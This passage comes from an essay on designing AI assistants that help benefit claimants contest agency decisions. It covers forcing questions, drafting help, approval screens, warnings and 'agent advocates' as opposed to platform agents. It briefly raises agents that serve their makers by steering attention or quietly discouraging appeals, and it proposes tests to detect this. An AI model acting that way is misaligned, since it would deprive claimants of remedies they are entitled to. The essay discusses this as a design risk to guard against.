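In Chen and colleagues' study, the tool saved time and made readers feel that they understood more, but 16 participants were too few to show whether they actually did. Google's trial of simplified texts likewise found that readers' confidence rose on more subjects than their comprehension did. Chen and colleagues also checked the tool's content against the judgments beforehand, so readers never had to use the links for their main purpose, catching mistakes. Still, a claimant can read such an account in a minute or two and learn the deadline from it.

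### Asking what she thinks went wrong

The next screen has one question:

> What did the agency get wrong, if anything? A sentence is enough, or you can skip this.

The assistant waits until the user has typed her own answer, that she can't sit for more than twenty minutes, before it shows its finding that the letter never mentions her surgeon's report. People who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt it, whereas someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the two. Researchers call techniques that make people think at the moment of decision "cognitive forcing functions".

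In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test with 199 Americans. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, which were wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

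When the AI was wrong, 8% of people who saw its suggestion immediately still found the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those using "forcing" designs, which made them answer, wait or click before seeing it. Without AI, 49% found it, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. With right and wrong advice combined, people did about equally well with the immediate and forcing designs, which implies that the forcing designs also led people to reject some good suggestions. Answering first worked no better than waiting, and participants found the forcing designs more complex to use.

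These devices don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three of these devices failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. It also cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the relevant sentence of the letter makes checking easier, unlike a page of legal reasoning.

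Some claimants won't know what to type. After the main test in Chen and colleagues' study, participants tried the chatbot DeepSeek on a third judgment, and one said they would have been "like a headless fly" if they hadn't read similar cases first. If a claimant leaves the box empty, the assistant could split its question into smaller ones. Caputo suggests doing this for people who comment on draft regulations, by asking how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. These questions suit an appeal too, provided the claimant can also answer in her own words.

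But suggestions can steer people. The tool in *AI-Voyager* (2026) helps citizens question proposed laws. Its users felt that their conclusions were their own, but the questions it suggested influenced which issues they looked at. One user said they would want to choose their questions more deliberately if their voice had more impact. A list of common official errors might likewise distract the worker from her real objection, which could be that the rule itself is unfair. The assistant should therefore ask the open question before it suggests anything.

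### As much drafting help as she wants

> How would you like to write the appeal?
>
> - Write a draft for me to check.
> - Show me an appeal from another case, and I'll write mine.
> - I'll write it. Ask me about the weak points.

None of these options is clearly wrong. In the maths trial, guided help did not harm pupils' performance on a later test, and in the cover-letter trial, people learned from finished examples. A claimant in pain with two days left should take the first option. Someone who expects another reassessment next year may prefer one of the others.

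*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that works like the third option. It picks out the claims in a user's essay and the reasons for them, looks for reasons that don't support their claim, and asks about one problem at a time without giving the answer. In an appeal, it might ask which document shows that she can't sit for long. Only four people tried this version, too few to show whether anyone's arguments improved. One said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", and another complained that it asked about something the next sentences already answered.

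An assistant can also teach people to ask for help more precisely. In *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), 40 students had a short training in asking for help, then used a chatbot while learning to program websites. For half of them, the software also rated each question. When a question was vague, it offered a choice of topics and of kinds of help, such as a hint, an example or a check of the student's work.

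Even before any correction, 65% of the coached students' questions in the second task were specific, compared with 34% of the others'. Right after the tasks, the two groups had learned about the same amount. A week later, the coached students were still 1.9 points above their starting score on a six-point test, while the others were only 0.3 points above theirs. But only 17 coached and 13 uncoached students came back, and they may differ from those who didn't. By then the coached students' questions were no longer clearly more specific, so they may have retained what they learned but lost the habit of asking specific questions.

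This kind of coaching would start when the worker types "make it stronger". The assistant would ask whether she means the medical evidence or the argument about the rule, and whether she wants a rewrite or an explanation of what is weak. This adds a step each time. In an earlier classroom version, the prompts appeared at every other message, and some students found them annoying. The later version showed no prompt when a question was already clear, and students could skip the prompts that did appear.

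### Approval where only she can judge

Before filing, the assistant shows her the finished appeal and asks about three things:

An assistant that helps with a disability claim can check facts with the claimant and let them decide what to disclose. If the claimant says they can walk 50 metres but 200 is entered on the form, the assistant can ask which is right and whether the distance is the same every day. If the surgeon's report also mentions the claimant's antidepressants, the assistant can ask whether to send the whole report or only the pages about their back. When the agency wants the claimant to declare that everything in the claim is true, the assistant can show them the full declaration.

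The assistant's three questions concern a fact that only she knows, a choice about her privacy and a legal commitment. It doesn't ask her to approve the postcode or the file format, because people who are asked to approve everything will soon click without reading.

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* similarly proposes that users review anything that could affect their eligibility, and that an agent not tick a legal declaration unless the user has seen the full text. The article also describes how, in 2015, the tax software company Intuit began faxing food stamp applications to state agencies and named itself as the applicants' authorised representative. Some applications arrived containing only symbols. Intuit soon shut the service down, leaving many families unsure of the status of their applications.

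An approval screen is useful only if people notice mistakes on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. Before deciding, some people had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

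People who had to identify assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically clear only against the group asked the "what if" question, not against the group without questions. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which question worked better. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, yet the assumptions group ended with 45 people and the group without questions with 60, so the least patient may have dropped out. At most, these results support adding one question about an assumption the appeal depends on, such as whether she really couldn't do any seated job.

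The timing of approval also matters. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, Downs reports on interviews the UK government's AI Studio held with carers, advisers and charity workers. People who act for others usually explore the options before they do anything, and Downs concludes that agents should give users separate times and places to plan and to act. Ad Hoc's mock-up also has buttons to pause an agent and undo its actions. In an appeal, undoing an action may come too late, because an official could already have read the wrong walking distance and may see a correction as a changed story.

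### Warnings about unusual decisions

Suppose she wins. From then on the assistant handles routine letters without showing them to her, until one of them changes something:

> Your payment will fall by $14 a month from May because the agency now counts your partner's travel allowance as income, which it didn't do last year. You can object until 2 June.

A warning like this draws citizens' attention back to what delegation lets them overlook. People already seem to rely on software to notice problems. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* reports that more than 5 million people a month use the company's app to check their food stamp balance and manage their benefits. For many, the app is the first place they learn that an expected payment hasn't arrived.

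Software can easily detect a missing payment, but a wrong decision is harder to detect. Because most letters are correct, even a good detector would raise many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 letters contain a mistake, a detector that catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of the correct letters would produce 65 warnings, only 16 of them justified. People who receive three false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore the warnings. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the correct letters, it would produce about 26 warnings, most of them justified.

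The assistant could reduce this problem by separating facts from suspicions. It can report every cut, refusal or new condition without having to judge whether the decision is right, and save the words "possible mistake" for cases where it is fairly sure. It should report each change when it happens, because people can easily ignore a monthly summary, like the toll statements.

### A record she can hand to someone else

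Throughout the case, the assistant keeps a file that belongs to the citizen. It holds the letter, her own first sentence about what was wrong, each draft, what went to the agency and when, and any open questions. She can press one button to turn it into a two-page summary for an adviser. When they rehearse a hearing, the assistant can use the file to show her where her answers differ from what she sent.

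Ad Hoc's mock-up has a similar timeline, with an explanation for each action and a button to reach a person. It also shows the agent's confidence in each part of the work, with 95% for knowing which documents to send but only 68% for appeals, and passes weak areas to a human reviewer. These numbers would help only if someone had checked them against how often the agent is right.

The record matters most when another person takes over. Downs found that parents, carers and charities often help people deal with government, and concludes that agents need to allow for this. An adviser who can see in five minutes what has happened so far can spend the rest of the appointment on what the worker doesn't understand. Because the file contains medical details and perhaps private doubts about the case, the worker should be able to choose which parts to share. She also needs to be able to keep the file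 if she cancels the subscription.

People who give legal help have long combined it with teaching. In the "legal empowerment" movement, community paralegals (trained laypeople, not lawyers' assistants) help their neighbours use the law and explain it as they go. *What Do We Know about Legal Empowerment?* (Goodwin and Maru, 2017) reviews 199 studies of this work. Many of them reported that people knew more about the law or were more willing to act, and also that they obtained remedies. This suggests that helping and teaching can go together. But the studies used very different methods, and organisations may be readier to publish their successes. The findings may also not carry over to AI assistants, because a paralegal can see that a client looks lost, or go with her to the office.

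### Whether teaching restores the burden

All these features take effort, and an agent is useful because it saves effort. If the worker has to study her case before she can appeal, the designers have replaced the burden of learning that the agency imposed with one of their own. The people most likely to give up would be those who used to give up on the agency's forms.

In the invented example with 1,000 wrong refusals, 324 people sustained an appeal when the agent helped at every step after they noticed the mistake. If the extra screens made a tenth of the people who would have filed give up, that number would fall to 292. To offset this, the share who notice the mistake would have to rise from 50% to about 56%. A plain account of the decision might well achieve this, but a compulsory lesson on disability law probably wouldn't, since it reaches only people who have already noticed.

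Designers can avoid most of the problem by making the teaching optional and offering it when the stakes are high, such as before a hearing, after an accusation of fraud or when the agency demands a large repayment. Learning about the case before a hearing also helps the citizen win it. If the deadline is tomorrow and the rules allow her to add reasons later, the assistant should file first and explain afterwards.

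But optional teaching may mostly reach people who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the first group, but only from 3% to 6% in the second, a gain that could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to replace. This suggests keeping the compulsory parts very simple. An assistant could require everyone to confirm facts such as how far they can walk, and make practising arguments optional.

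A claimant may also have good reasons to refuse all of it. She may be ill, or care about the money and not about administrative law. The assistant can still tell her about the decision and the deadline, so that she remains able to notice a problem even if she never learns to write an appeal.

### Agents that answer to their users

A company has little commercial reason to add steps that users may find tiresome, and it may have reasons to leave out warnings. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They expect most early agents to be "platform agents", which large technology companies control and use to collect data, steer attention and favour their own business. They propose instead an "agent advocate", which acts only for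 its user and runs on her own device or on an encrypted private server.

Their examples come mostly from shopping, search and social media, but the distinction also applies to official business. An agent that a benefits agency supplies to claimants is a go-between. The United Arab Emirates requires agentic AI in half of government sectors, services and operations by 2028, according to its government's *Agentic AI for Government Services*. Such agents may handle renewals well. But claimants may doubt a state agent's loyalty in a dispute, so the state could pay an independent body to run an advocate, as some states do with legal aid.

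To make agent advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for three measures:

- The public should have access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own.
- Agents should follow open standards, so that they can work with one another and with any service. These would include credentials that state what an agent can do and who is responsible for it.
- Regulators should stop platforms from shutting out competing agents.

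Kapoor and colleagues also consider several objections. People may prefer a platform's agent for convenience, since hundreds of millions already use the companies' chatbots. A firm that begins by serving users may later change direction. Earlier attempts to decentralise digital services often failed. They reply that even moving part of the way would reduce the harm, and that agents make the attempt easier than before because an agent can work across several platforms without its user having to persuade everyone else to switch.

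They have a weaker answer to the objection that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, a problem they acknowledge is far from solved. Running a model on the worker's own laptop keeps the provider from reading her file, but the model could still be too quick to discourage appeals. Outsiders could test for this by giving different agents the same hundred refusals, some of them mistaken, and comparing how often each recommends an appeal. The comparison would be most useful for agents from companies that also sell software to the agency.

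### Pooling similar grievances

A private advocate sees only its own user's case. An assistant with many users could look for patterns across cases, as the Robodebt lawyers did, if the users agreed to it:

> 31 other users received a refusal that left out a specialist's report. They can't see your name. Would you like to keep your case private, have it counted anonymously, or let a legal aid adviser contact you?

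Behind this screen, pooling might work as follows:

1. With the user's consent, the assistant reduces her case to a few facts, such as the benefit, the month, the rule and the suspected error.
2. A separate service counts matching cases. It reports nothing until there are enough of them that nobody can guess who is involved.
3. An adviser reads some of the full files, again with consent, and checks whether the agency really made the same mistake in each.
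4. Each person then decides whether to join a complaint, and remains free to accept a settlement.

Kapoor and colleagues briefly argue that people rarely act together against platforms because organising takes too much effort, and that agents could do some of this work. No study has tested this idea with benefit claims.

A pool of shared cases must be large enough to reveal a faulty rule. Suppose a rule wrongly affects 2,000 people, 5% of them use a particular assistant, and 30% of those users agree to share their cases. The assistant would receive 30 cases, probably enough for the fault to be noticed. If the rule affected only 100 people, it would receive one or two. Ten assistants of the same size could pool about 15 cases, but only if they reported to a common service. An ombudsman or a legal aid organisation would be better placed to run that service than any of the competing companies.

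Pooling data carries risks for the people included. A rare illness in a small town can identify someone even without a name. People who have just lost their income may also agree to things they would otherwise refuse, so each use of the data needs separate consent. The pattern may be false, for instance if the missing reports had nothing to do with the rule. An office may also dismiss similar letters from 31 agents as mass-produced, so one joint complaint with 31 names would probably work better.

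Agencies could look for patterns too. Caputo proposes using AI to group public comments on draft rules by the objection they raise, and having the agency answer each group. Identical letters would count as a sign of how many people care, but not as separate evidence. An agency that grouped appeals the same way might find a faulty rule before a lawyer did.

### What public bodies have to supply

An assistant can't explain reasons that the agency never gave. A refusal letter should therefore state the facts and rule the official relied on, the missing evidence, and who is responsible for the decision. Caputo thinks AI makes individual explanations cheap enough to replace standard letters. These explanations would have to come from the case file, and somebody would have to check that they match the real grounds for the decision.

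Claimants also need to see the rules, including those written into software. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) tabulates 15 challenges to automated decisions about benefits and related services, and records how much of the evidence about the system the challengers could see.

| Access to the evidence | Succeeded | Still open | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |

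The pattern fits the idea that access helps people win, but success can also bring access. For example, the list records Robodebt as a case with full access because of the Royal Commission, which began after the scheme had ended. Well-known victories are also more likely to appear on such a list than forgotten defeats.

Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, describing its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Without such a file, an assistant might compare two refusals without detecting that different versions of the software had produced them. Caputo would also require an update that in effect changes a rule to go through the same procedure as an open change to that rule.

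Agents also need access to public portals. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make them offer a programming interface to authorised ones. If public portals gave agents access in the same way, blocks on automated visitors wouldn't shut out a claimant who can't use the website herself. This may take time. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that American benefits software has to work with proprietary mainframes, and that agencies often depend on a few large contractors under inflexible contracts.

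Propel suggests that agents should label the applications they help with, so that agencies can track whether these run into particular problems. Labels would make errors easier to find, but they would also let officials take labelled applications less seriously. Agencies that require labels should publish how often labelled and unlabelled applications succeed.

Finally, claimants need to be able to reach a person. In Ad Hoc's mock-up of a permit application, the applicant can contact a named official at each office involved. This is of little use if the official can only read out what the applicant's agent has already seen. If the agency's software has left out the surgeon's report, the worker needs someone who can open the file, read the report and correct the decision. That person should be available by phone and at a counter as well as online, because some people who need help will have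 no agent, or one that has stopped working.
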